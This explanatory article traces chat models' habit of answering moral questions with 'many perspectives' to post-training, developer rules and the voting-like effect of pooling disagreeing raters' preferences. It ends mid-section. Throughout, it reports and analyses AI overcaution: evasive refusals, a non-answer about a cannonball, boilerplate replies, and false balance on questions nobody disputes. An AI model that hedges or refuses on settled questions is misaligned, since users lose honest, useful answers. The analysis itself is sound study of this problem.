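# Why chat models answer moral questions with "there are many perspectives": the training causes

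## The balanced answer and how a chat model is trained

A chat model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that replies to what a user types. It is built on a large language model, which has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. When a user asks a moral or political question, the reply often describes the matter as complex, lists arguments on each side and reaches no conclusion. Researchers and developers have offered several explanations, most of which attribute this to some part of the model's training.

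A balanced answer lists several views on a question and endorses none of them. Its stock form, the template, opens with words such as "this is a complex issue" and then goes through the arguments. When Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the start of a sentence on abortion access, the model completed it with nearly those words. A committed answer states which view is right or better, even if it expresses some doubt. A refusal declines to address the question.

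Abortion divides people deeply, while hardly anyone defends cruelty for fun. The table shows four made-up replies to a question about each topic. A committed answer on abortion could equally take the opposite side.

| Kind of reply | Should abortion be legal? | Is cruelty for fun wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Committed answer | "Yes. A woman's claim over her own body outweighs the claims of an early fetus." | "Yes. It causes suffering and nothing justifies it." |
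| Committed answer with stated doubt | "I lean towards yes, but the moral status of the fetus is a hard question and I could be wrong." | "Yes, though I am less sure whether the suffering or the cruel motive is what makes it wrong." |
| Balanced answer | "This is a complex issue. Some people stress bodily autonomy, others the life of the fetus." | "This is a complex issue. Many traditions condemn cruelty, while some thinkers doubt that moral facts exist." |
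| Refusal | "I can't discuss abortion." | "I can't discuss cruelty." |

On abortion the balanced answer passes for good manners. On cruelty it is bizarre, because whoever writes it has to hunt for a dissenter.

Hedging is a broader term than "balanced answer" and covers any wording that weakens or withholds a conclusion. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how steady models' judgments are, includes a five-point scale for hedging. A direct argument with no caveats scores 1, and a reply with so many competing perspectives that a reader can hardly find a position in it scores 5. A balanced answer belongs at 5, and a committed answer with one stated doubt at about 2. Even an answer that scores 5 reflects a choice about which views to include. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) argues that, on political questions, it seems impossible to take no view without refusing to answer, and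 that an answer that tried to represent every position would be far too long to read.

### From base model to chat model

Training starts with a base model, a language model that has learned only to continue text. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to John McCain, an internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a finished chat model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

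In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts paired with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write such answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and ended up with some 13,000 training prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Later sets are much larger, with 2.1 million SFT examples in the recipe for Olmo 3, an open model, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Models also pick up turns of phrase at this step, and a stock opening can evidently come from one identifiable kind of example. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the developers of the earlier Olmo 2 removed prompts that mentioned a date cutoff from one of their SFT sets because training on them had led the model to preface its replies with "As an AI language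 model...".

Next, raters, the people who compare or score answers for training, rank several answers to the same prompt. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine at a time and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers had only one rater label most comparisons. They also had raters note whether an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgment.

In AI feedback, a language model can replace the rater by reading a written principle and picking the answer that fits it better. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used roughly ten principles to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic. The model first criticised its own answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the rewritten answers became SFT data. Later, a model compared pairs of answers against the same sort of principle. AI feedback is cheap to scale up, but the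 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the trained model may inherit the judging model's biases.

From the comparisons the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices as well as possible, on the assumption that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

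When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. When one answer leads by 2, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is about 88%. The scores don't record the rater's reasons. If raters tend to mark down answers that take sides, those answers get lower scores, whether the raters were being fair-minded or merely disliked the side taken.

Preference optimisation then trains the model towards the preferred kind of answer. In the InstructGPT version the model maximises, on average, the quantity

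r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model now gives to that answer, and π_SFT(y|x) the probability it gave after SFT. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, and β sets its strength. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, describe alongside the older method, does without a separate reward model. It works straight from the pairs and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

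Lambert's outline of current practice also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Nobody can check a verdict on abortion this way, so the proposed causes of the balanced answer lie mainly in the earlier training steps.

### The proposed causes and two rivals

Four features of post-training could each produce the habit:

- Ratings by people who disagree. Raters on opposite sides of a question each mark down the other side's answer, and the balanced answer does best on average. This cause enters with the comparisons, and the reward model passes it on.
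- Written rules and harmlessness principles. Developers ask for caution in certain cases, and the model learns to be cautious in many more. Rules can shape both the SFT answers and the comparisons.
- Refusal data, meaning examples in which the right answer is to decline a request. A model trained on them may back away from moral questions that merely resemble the declined requests. Such data can enter at either step: *Alignment Pretraining* lists 10,957 SFT examples and 2,203 comparison pairs in the Olmo 3 recipe from CoCoNot, a dataset about when to decline.
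- Distillation, the training of one model (the student) on answers written by another (the teacher). The student copies the teacher's balanced answers together with its knowledge. This happens chiefly in SFT, though other models have a hand in the comparisons too. For 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1 did the judging over a pool of 23 open models.

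These causes can combine. When a user asked InstructGPT what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect their own instructions. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility (admitting the limits of what one knows), and the raters may have rewarded hedging itself, which the reward model then learned to favor. If so, a written rule affected the model's answers through ratings, even on a question with no moral content. The evidence for this is a few hand-picked examples. Bai and colleagues are more confident in attributing an earlier Anthropic assistant's frequent refusals of controversial questions to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts.

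Another explanation is that developers intend the balanced answer. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of its guidance to reviewers. A developer can also get this effect without training by using a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the conversation begins. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which includes an instruction to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on political topics where debate is ongoing. Policies like these explain balanced answers about abortion well, but they explain balanced answers about cruelty poorly, because there is almost no debate about it. Some standards are broader, however. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) contains a standard for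 assessing neutrality that calls for balanced presentation on normative "should" questions generally. If a developer applied it literally outside politics, a balanced answer about cruelty would be the intended result.

The other rival explanation is the text used to train the base model. Encyclopaedias and textbooks set out positions without choosing between them, and a model could learn to do the same from them. In an example from Bhatia and colleagues, a base model starts out neutral on whether to stop immigration and becomes more favourable to it during post-training, the opposite of what the four proposed causes would lead us to expect. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, suggest that the caution plausibly comes from post-training and the ability to assemble perspectives from the earlier training, though they call this an inference.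 The two stages have also become less distinct. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes mixing instruction data, and worked reasoning written by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, into the later part of base-model training. A base model trained this way could already have copied its balanced answers from that data.

### Human disagreement, model uncertainty and topic charge

People who object to hedging on moral questions may say that it has nothing to do with real uncertainty. That claim is unclear until they say which of three things they are comparing the hedging with. The first is human disagreement, which is how far people divide on a question and can be measured with a poll. The second is model uncertainty, which is how unsettled the model's own verdict is. A researcher can measure this by making the model choose and reading off the probability it gives each option, or by rewording the question and counting how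 often the verdict changes. The third is topic charge, which is how sensitive or emotional a topic is, whether or not people divide on it.

Whether it is wrong to torture a cat for fun is a highly charged question, but almost everyone agrees on the answer. Suppose that a model, when it has to choose, gives "wrong" a probability of 99% under every wording, so it has almost no uncertainty either. If the same model answers the open question with the "many perspectives" template, its hedging matches only how charged the topic is, not human disagreement or the model's own uncertainty.

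Suppose a model gives balanced answers on abortion and euthanasia and committed answers on torturing cats and keeping slaves, but when it has to choose, it settles on one option with 95% probability in all four cases. Its hedging matches human disagreement but not its own uncertainty, which is the same for all four questions. How charged the topic is does not explain the difference either, since all four are charged. One critic could therefore call the model well calibrated and another could call its hedging baseless, and both would be describing the same replies correctly. Which measure matters depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to be fair to both sides on abortion will care about human disagreement, whereas a user who takes hedging as a sign of how sure the model is will be misled.

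Model uncertainty is the hardest of the three to measure. Asking the model is unreliable, because *Think Again!* (2025) found that models reported noticeably more neutral stances than their answers to specific questions revealed. Low uncertainty is a reason to expect a committed answer, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is right. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model rewarded for the quality of its moral arguments committed to verdicts more readily and more stably, but it also accepted the user's framing more often and did worse at matching fables to their morals.

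### What each kind of evidence can show

Developers' documents can show that they asked for neutrality, and on which topics, but not that training produced it. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 post that fine-tuning sometimes fell short of what the company intended.

If people or reward models score balanced answers above committed ones, training on those scores rewards a model for producing balanced answers. Studies of ratings reveal this incentive, but they don't show whether any developer trained on similar scores, or how large the effect is after accounting for the drift penalty and all the other training data.

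Only training experiments can establish a cause directly, because the experimenter changes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on two different datasets, and the dataset built from users' conversations with GPT-3.5 left the models more neutral. Such experiments show what can produce a balanced answer, which may not be what produced it in a commercial model. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a model that researchers successfully trained with DPO to take no stance. Preference optimisation can therefore produce neutrality when that is the goal, but ordinary ratings may or may not favour neutral answers.

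A released model's answers usually don't show which parts of its training caused them. Neuman and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to eight released models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. When the prompt demanded a decision, the models often gave caveats first but rarely failed to choose. Mistral Medium 3.1 was an exception, declining to choose in either version of the trolley problem. The researchers could not separate the effects of each company's training steps, which are proprietary. Tam points out that a test offering only "agree" and "disagree" rules out a balanced answer in advance, so it can show which side a model picks but not whether the model would otherwise have said "there are many perspectives".

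## What developers told raters and models to do

In February 2023, while conservative commentators in the United States were accusing ChatGPT of liberal bias, OpenAI published part of the guidelines for its raters, whom it calls reviewers. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduces the passage on "culture war" topics. When asked about a controversial topic, the assistant should "offer to describe some viewpoints of people and movements". Where it can, it should break a politically loaded question into simpler requests for information. It should not side with a political party or "judge one group as good or bad". OpenAI's post announcing the guidelines contains the broader instruction to avoid taking a position on controversial topics.

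A reviewer who applied this advice to "Should abortion be legal?" would mark down both "yes" and "no". The best-scoring reply would describe what people on each side believe, which is nearly what the body of the template does. The advice explains the template's opening less well, because the published passage contains no instruction to announce that an issue is complex. An offer to describe some viewpoints, taken literally, would also be shorter than the template, because the assistant would first ask whether the user wanted to hear them.

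The guidelines covered more than party politics. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) reports that the culture-war section named abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights, along with "cultural conflicts based on values, morality, and lifestyle". A cautious reviewer could apply that phrase to almost any moral question. The guidelines were dated July 2022, and OpenAI updated them that December, shortly after ChatGPT's release. The company therefore already had a policy of neutrality when the accusations of bias in February 2023 gave it another reason for one.

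The rule applied only to the assistant's own views. If a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the assistant was to write it without qualifiers. It was not to argue for genocide, slavery or terrorist attacks in its own voice, though it could describe the arguments of historical people and movements. ChatGPT did not always follow these instructions. The Verge's list of complaints includes a refusal to write the fossil-fuel argument and a statement that using a racial slur is never morally permissible, even to disarm a nuclear bomb. The statement about slurs is an implausibly firm answer to a moral question.

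OpenAI's guidelines covered a few categories rather than every case. Reviewers used them to rate possible answers to a range of example inputs, and the model then generalised from the ratings to whatever users typed, as OpenAI explained in the 2023 post. A rule about controversial topics could therefore affect how the model answers the question of cruelty. Answers without a verdict were rated well on certain questions, but the ratings did not include the reason. The model might learn to withhold a verdict when people disagree, or whenever a question sounds moral. If nearly all the moral questions in the rated set were contested, the model could not learn the difference from the ratings.

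### The Model Spec

In May 2024 OpenAI published a much longer document, the first draft of its *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI meant it to guide the researchers and data labelers who produce training data from human feedback. Under the spec, the assistant "should not have personal opinions or an agenda to change the user's perspective". When a topic has several viewpoints, it should describe the significant ones, give the best reasoning for each and explain how much support each has.

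The template usually leaves out how much support each view has. Asked about cruelty for fun, a model that followed the whole rule would have to add that almost nobody defends it, which would bring the reply close to a committed answer. Asked about abortion, it would have to report that people are deeply divided. So if labelers had applied the 2024 draft exactly, it would have produced balanced answers that at least told the user how far people disagree.

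Another default in the draft was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) illustrates it with a user who believes that the Earth is flat. The ideal assistant first says that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere. When the user insists, it replies that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it is not there to persuade. OpenAI rated as non-ideal a reply that declined to endorse the claim and called it a misconception. A capable model has no doubt about the Earth's shape, so a labeler who rewarded the softer reply would teach it to withhold a conclusion because the user disliked it. OpenAI asked for public comments on this principle in particular, citing the risk of reinforcing misinformation.

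Real doubt had a rule of its own. OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Some made-up values show how such a ranking ties hedging to uncertainty. Give the five outcomes 4, 3, 2, 1 and −4 points, and let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right. The expected scores are then:

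- confident answer: 4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4
- hedged answer: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1
- no answer: 2

With these values, the model does best by answering confidently when p is above about 83%, hedging when p is between 50% and 83%, and giving no answer when p is below 50%.

The rule on objectivity applies regardless of the model's confidence. Even a model that assigned 99% probability to its verdict on euthanasia would have to withhold it. OpenAI was therefore asking for two kinds of hedging, one that depends on the model's uncertainty and one that depends on the topic. Users often cannot tell which kind a reply contains.

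OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 12 February 2025 sets different rules for different kinds of question. For factual questions, the assistant should favour the position with the strongest scientific support. For moral questions such as "Should euthanasia be legal?", it should generally set out laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". But it should say clearly that fundamental human rights violations such as genocide and slavery are wrong, and where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", it should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality".

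| Question | Reply that OpenAI accepts | Reply that OpenAI marks as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Do you believe in affirmative action? | It is a complex topic; supporters argue one thing, critics another | None given for this case |
| Is it better to adopt a dog or buy from a breeder? | The merits of each | Adoption is often the better choice, for ethical reasons |
| Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | Yes, of course | It is a complex question with many differing perspectives |
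| Would it be okay to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war? (yes or no only) | Yes | No; or: the question is complex and has no easy answer |

OpenAI accepts the template's wording on affirmative action but rejects nearly the same wording on tall people in sport, so a labeler or model applying the rule has to decide whether a valid opposing view exists. OpenAI's examples are mostly extreme cases. Cruelty to animals is not a human rights violation, so a direct answer about it depends on the general clause about moral ambiguity. Secret adultery is harder to classify because most people condemn it, but some would defend it in a particular marriage. A labeler could reasonably treat the question as contested or as settled.

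The dog example extends the default to a subject few people would call a political controversy. The rejected reply gives reasons for its view on dog adoption, but OpenAI objected that its "overly moralistic tone" might put off people with good reasons for choosing a breeder. A labeler who followed this example could reasonably mark down moral verdicts on ordinary subjects.

The February text also marks "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" as a violation when a user says that taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had offered almost the same sentence as the ideal reply to the flat-Earth believer. The cases differ, since only the user who complained about taxes had asked for an argument, but the newer example at least discourages using the phrase as a reply to every disagreement.

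OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025 keeps the rule on moral questions and adds some restraints. The assistant may explain that a theory or practice has no factual support, but it should not offer "blanket condemnation" or try to persuade the user. It should present less familiar cultural, religious and political traditions respectfully and in context. If asked about the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, it should mention human rights criticisms of some of its rulings without adding that modern courts ought to replace it.

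The October text applies a similar reserve to personal decisions. In one example, a user who is no longer sure about a boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. OpenAI accepts a reply that says only the user can decide and then asks when things began to change. It rejects a firm yes because it "answers the question for the user". The model may well be uncertain after one sentence about the relationship, but OpenAI gives respect for the user's autonomy as the reason, and that reason would apply even if the model knew much more.

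Later revisions dealt with other matters, such as the principles for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI added in December 2025 and announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). OpenAI's essay *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still lists objectivity among the defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user who asks for a one-sided argument should therefore get one, but the model should not start taking sides because of the mood of a conversation.

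### Constitutional AI

People used OpenAI's 2022 guidelines to rate answers, and OpenAI trained the model on those ratings. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in December 2022, a language model applies the written principles directly.

1. A model that has learned only to be helpful answers prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. Many of its answers are harmful.
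2. The researchers draw a principle at random and have the model criticise its answer in the light of it, then rewrite the answer to meet the criticism. They repeat this several times, with a fresh draw each time.
3. They use the rewritten answers for SFT, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that the model stays useful.
4. The new model writes two answers to each prompt. A judge model reads both, together with a principle drawn at random, and chooses between them as in a multiple-choice test. The probability that it gives each option becomes the training label.
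5. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and on human comparisons of helpfulness, and then use it for reinforcement learning.

Because the principle changes from one comparison to the next, the reward model learns something like an average over the list. Suppose the judge prefers answer B to answer A 90% of the time under one principle and 70% under another, and the researchers draw the two equally often. The reward model's best prediction is then 80%, which means scoring B higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. A balanced answer could gain a lead in this way even if no principle mentions balance, as long as several principles slightly favour it.

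Bai and colleagues wanted to replace Anthropic's evasive April 2022 assistant with a model that would engage with harmful requests and explain its objections. They report that the new model was virtually never evasive, but by evasion they chiefly meant refusal. A model that no longer refuses has to say something else, and a list of perspectives is an easy, harmless substitute.

They also report that training for too long made some models too harsh towards users who made harmful requests. Others attached boilerplate to most of their replies to such requests, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The remedies included rewriting some of the principles and keeping the judge's labels from becoming too extreme. The boilerplate shows that AI feedback can produce a stock phrase and spread it across many unrelated prompts, but it isn't direct evidence about the "many perspectives" template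 because the phrase has nothing to do with moral disagreement.

### What a rule against giving offence rewards

In May 2023 Anthropic published the principles it was then using for Claude. One tells the judge to choose the response with the "least objectionable, offensive, unlawful, deceptive, inaccurate, or harmful content", and others to choose the one "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive" to people from non-Western cultures or poorer countries. Another tells it to avoid responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious or overly-reactive".

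A judge that considers only how many readers an answer would offend might compare two answers to "Is it wrong to eat meat from factory farms?" Answer A says yes, because the animals suffer. Answer B describes the views of farmers, shoppers and animal advocates without taking a side. If 30 readers in 100 would object to A and 5 would object to B, the judge picks B. It would still pick B if A said no and, say, 35 readers objected. New research might show that the animals suffer far more than anyone had thought. That would strengthen the case for yes, but the judge would still pick B if the same 30 readers objected to a yes.

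If it estimated offence accurately, the same judge would prefer a balanced answer on factory farming but a committed one on cruelty for fun. Saying plainly that such cruelty is wrong might offend one reader in 100, while treating the question as open would offend many. The judge's preferences would therefore follow human disagreement fairly closely.

This rule would produce a balanced answer on cruelty only if the judge made a mistake. For instance, the judge might treat any firm verdict on an emotional subject as risky because people often complain about such verdicts. Hedging would then depend on how emotionally charged the topic is. This mistake is plausible for a language model that has to predict how readers would react, but no item in Anthropic's list requires it.

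The actual principle is also less crude than the rule in the example. It penalises inaccuracy and deception as well as offence, so a judge could prefer a blunt, true answer to a misleading list of views. It does not specify how to weigh a small inaccuracy against a small offence, and on a question of value the judge may find no inaccuracy to weigh.

The principle about preachiness may not reduce hedging, because a moral verdict is more likely to sound preachy than a neutral list of opinions. On a contested question, a judge applying the principle may therefore favour the balanced answer too. The principle would still count against a balanced answer that ends with a short lecture on respecting all points of view.

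### Instructions against evasion

Anthropic has since replaced the list with a long constitution that explains the company's reasons, and published a new version in January 2026. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid deliberate vagueness and to give honest assessments even when they are unwelcome. On contested political topics, Anthropic asks Claude to be as reticent as a professional who deals with the public, providing balanced information and, by default, keeping its own opinion to itself. Anthropic adds that this reticence does not excuse false balance.

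These instructions are compatible if the model is open about what it is doing. "I'd rather not give my own view on abortion, but here are the main arguments" makes clear that the model is withholding its view. "This is a complex issue with many perspectives" leaves the user to guess whether the model has a view, has none, or thinks that no answer is better than another. Under the system prompt reproduced in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, the model should treat all moral and political questions as sincere inquiries. It can decline to share its political opinions because it does not want to influence people, but it need not deny having them. OpenAI, by contrast, accepts "I don't have any opinions on that" as a reply about affirmative action.

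OpenAI also says the assistant should never avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial, since refusing to discuss a polarising subject "is itself a form of agenda". Like Anthropic's early work on evasion, this rule is aimed at models that won't discuss a topic, so a balanced answer satisfies it completely.

Forum AI, a company outside the laboratories that builds automated judges from experts' reasoning, also published a standard for news and politics, in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. Its judge first classifies the user's prompt, then applies the rules for that type. If the user asks for a one-sided argument, the judge counts supplying it as neutral and refusing as a failure. The model should correct a false premise in the user's question without overcorrecting. An answer also fails if it treats strongly and weakly supported claims as equal. If an answer presents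 itself as nuanced, the nuance must reflect real complexity in the content.

The rule about nuance is aimed at one-sided answers that use the language of nuance as cover, not at the template. An honest but empty list of views on a "should" question would probably pass, because the standard calls for balance on such questions. Forum AI shows that people and machines can apply its standard with reasonable consistency. When two experts rated the same answers for neutrality, their agreement was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The automated judge scored 0.86 against the experts' settled verdicts on F1, a measure that accounts for missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. However, the standard comes from an outside evaluator, so it is not evidence of what any laboratory used in training.

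In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that bars "woke" AI from federal contracts and requires the language models that agencies buy to show "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Companies that want to sell to the federal government, the largest buyer of technology in the United States, now have a commercial reason to keep their models from giving partisan verdicts. The order came three years after OpenAI's first reviewer guidelines, so it cannot have started the habit of hedging, but it may help sustain it. It also gives companies little reason to hedge on cruelty, which no party defends.

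### Why developers want balanced answers

OpenAI defends its rules by arguing that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and that an assistant exists "to assist humanity, not to shape it". A chat model with a fixed opinion on euthanasia would repeat it to everyone who asked, while a newspaper columnist who takes a side is one voice among many. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) reports that millions of people use ChatGPT each day. The company writes that its goal on such topics is to help people explore several perspectives and make up their own minds.

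OpenAI also makes an argument from legitimacy. In its 2026 essay, it explains why it wants models to follow instructions from the company, developers and users rather than judge for themselves what would benefit humanity. It says that if it trained models to act on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It adds that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make in ethics, so a more capable model would not remove the problem. Someone who thinks ethics has correct answers could accept this argument, because it concerns who is entitled to give those answers to everyone else.

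*Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) also favors balanced answers, after comparing the ways a model could respond to "Should abortion be legal?" Without guidance, the model might produce something opinionated or offensive. A canned refusal makes it useless on subjects that matter and can erase the people those subjects concern. An answer tailored to the user's position turns the model into an echo chamber. The paper therefore proposes that the model acknowledge the disagreement and set out the main viewpoints, following Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule, which requires articles to represent all significant published views fairly and proportionately.

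Because this proposal calls for proportion, it does not require a balanced answer to every moral question. A proportionate answer about cruelty would hardly mention the dissenters, just as an encyclopaedia does not give half of its article on the Earth to people who think it is flat. The arguments from autonomy and legitimacy are also much weaker where people already agree. For example, a user who asks whether cruelty for fun is wrong does not need protection from a company's opinion.

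The subjects that developers and researchers mark as sensitive can be very mixed. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to obtain neutral answers on topics that include abortion, animal testing and factory farming, but also bans on bottled water, school uniforms and gender reveal parties. People argue about all of these, but how strongly they disagree and how evenly they divide vary greatly. If a model learned a single style of answer for the whole list, its hedging would probably vary little with the degree of disagreement.

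OpenAI accepts that neutrality has drawbacks. The 2025 *Model Spec* concedes that the assistant may remain neutral on topics that some people consider morally wrong, and in its statement on intellectual freedom OpenAI writes that "too much caution can limit exploration". Readers may also assume that two positions have equal merit because they get paragraphs of equal length. The requirement to state the level of support was supposed to prevent this, and the template's clearest failures are answers that omit that information.

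### From the documents to the models

OpenAI does not claim that its models do what its documents describe, and it gives several reasons why they may not. Training may lag behind revisions to the documents, may accidentally teach something that contradicts them, and can never cover every situation. A model can also produce the right output in training for an unintended reason and then behave differently in new situations. Hedging about cruelty could be an example, if the model had learned to withhold a verdict on all moral questions when OpenAI meant only contested ones. The essay describes the general problem and does not say that this case occurred.

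The finished text of OpenAI's first *Model Spec* cannot have caused the balanced answers that ChatGPT gave in 2023. OpenAI published it in May 2024 and had not yet used it in that form, although parts of it drew on material already in use for training. The reviewer guidelines of 2022 could have caused those answers. After the February 2025 revision, OpenAI reported that its newer models followed the document significantly better than its best system from May 2024, with room for improvement. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* attributes most of the gain to better training and some of it possibly to changes in the policies themselves. This overall gain does not show how often the models gave a balanced answer where the document calls for a plain one.

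The link from Constitutional AI to the template is even weaker. Bai and colleagues applied their principles mainly to prompts that invited harmful replies, such as requests for help with a crime, and a question about euthanasia is not that kind of prompt. The principles could have favored balanced answers to such questions, as the factory-farming example suggests, but Anthropic's purpose was to make the model harmless.

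The documents clearly show that developers intended models to be neutral on political topics, as OpenAI has since 2022. By February 2025, OpenAI had extended this instruction to contested moral questions such as euthanasia. Since then, its instruction for questions that nobody seriously disputes has been to answer plainly, so a balanced answer about cruelty breaks OpenAI's rules. Models could give such answers because they apply the neutrality rule too broadly, but OpenAI and Anthropic describe no experiment in these documents that compares models trained with and without such a rule.

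## Why pooling the ratings of people who disagree can favour a balanced answer

The way training combines ratings could produce a model that avoids taking sides, even if the developer has no written rule about neutrality. Developers usually train one reward model on the choices of many raters, without identifying who made each choice. If the raters hold opposing views on abortion, the reward model still gives each answer a single score. The highest-scoring answer may be one that no group of raters likes best.

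Training fits the scores with the formula given earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model: P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where r_i is the score of answer i. The formula treats raters as interchangeable. If one rater picks the answer in favour of legal abortion and another picks the answer against it, the model treats their choices as two noisy measurements of the same underlying quality. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when raters really disagree, fitting the scores aggregates their preferences, much like a vote. In that case the developer has adopted a voting rule, perhaps without noticing.

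### The voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the rule is a version of the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers, and the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order. The proof covers any influence on a rater's choice that is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's values and carelessness.

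The result holds under ideal conditions. Siththaranjan and his co-authors assume unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite list of answers. They also assume the reward model can give each answer any score, and they add a small penalty on large scores so there is always a single best fit.

A short argument by Halpern and colleagues explains the result. Fitting moves each score up or down until no further change improves the predictions. At that point, the win rate that the model predicts for an answer, averaged over its opponents, equals the answer's actual average win rate:

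average over j of σ(r_i − r_j) = average over j of P(i beats j).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of answer i. The left-hand side increases with r_i, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Borda's rule rewards broad acceptability more than intense support. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the rule tends to select a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and its critics have long complained that it favours bland options. A balanced answer to a moral question is very bland, so the rule can favour it.

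### Two groups of raters

Suppose that raters compare three answers to "Should abortion be legal?": yes, no and a balanced answer. Half favour yes and half favour no. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each rater gives their own side's answer a utility of 2, the balanced answer 1.5 and the other side's answer −2. As in the model in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, and the pooled win rate is the average over raters.

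| Comparison | Raters who favour yes | Raters who favour no | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer beats "yes" | 38% | 97% | 67% |
| Balanced answer beats "no" | 97% | 38% | 67% |
| "Yes" beats "no" | 98% | 2% | 50% |

Every rater likes their own side's answer best, but the balanced answer beats each committed answer when the ratings are pooled. It loses by a modest margin (38% to 62%) among raters who agree with the committed answer and wins almost every time among those who don't. Its Borda count is 67%, compared with 41% for each committed answer, and the fitted reward model scores it about 0.73 higher than either.

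The balanced answer also has the highest average utility, 1.5 against 0, so a developer who chose by average utility instead of by vote would pick it too.

When the groups are unequal, the balanced answer loses a direct comparison with the majority's answer only if the majority exceeds about 79% of raters. The reward model, fitted to all three pairs equally often, ranks the balanced answer highest until the majority reaches about 84%. This threshold is higher because the model is also fitted to comparisons with the minority's answer. The balanced answer does better in those than the majority's answer does, because minority raters sometimes choose the balanced answer over their own side's but almost never choose the majority's.

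Average utility would favour the balanced answer for even longer, up to 87.5%. Comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count tends to give too little weight to extreme likes and dislikes. In their example, most users of an admissions chatbot are well-off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although the few who need the information would gain far more from it than the rest would lose. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone.

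When the result is close, it can depend on which answers the developer includes. If 82% of raters favour "yes", the balanced answer has the highest score only when "no" makes up more than about 22% of the sampled answers. Adding near-copies of "yes" or of the balanced answer can push "no" below that share and give "yes" the highest score, even though no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious weakness for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

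Some developers have several raters judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The balanced answer in the example would then lose its lead at 79% instead of 84%. With equal groups and enough raters per pair, however, its 67% win rate would rise to nearly 100% in the labels used to train the reward model.

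### How optimisation magnifies a small lead

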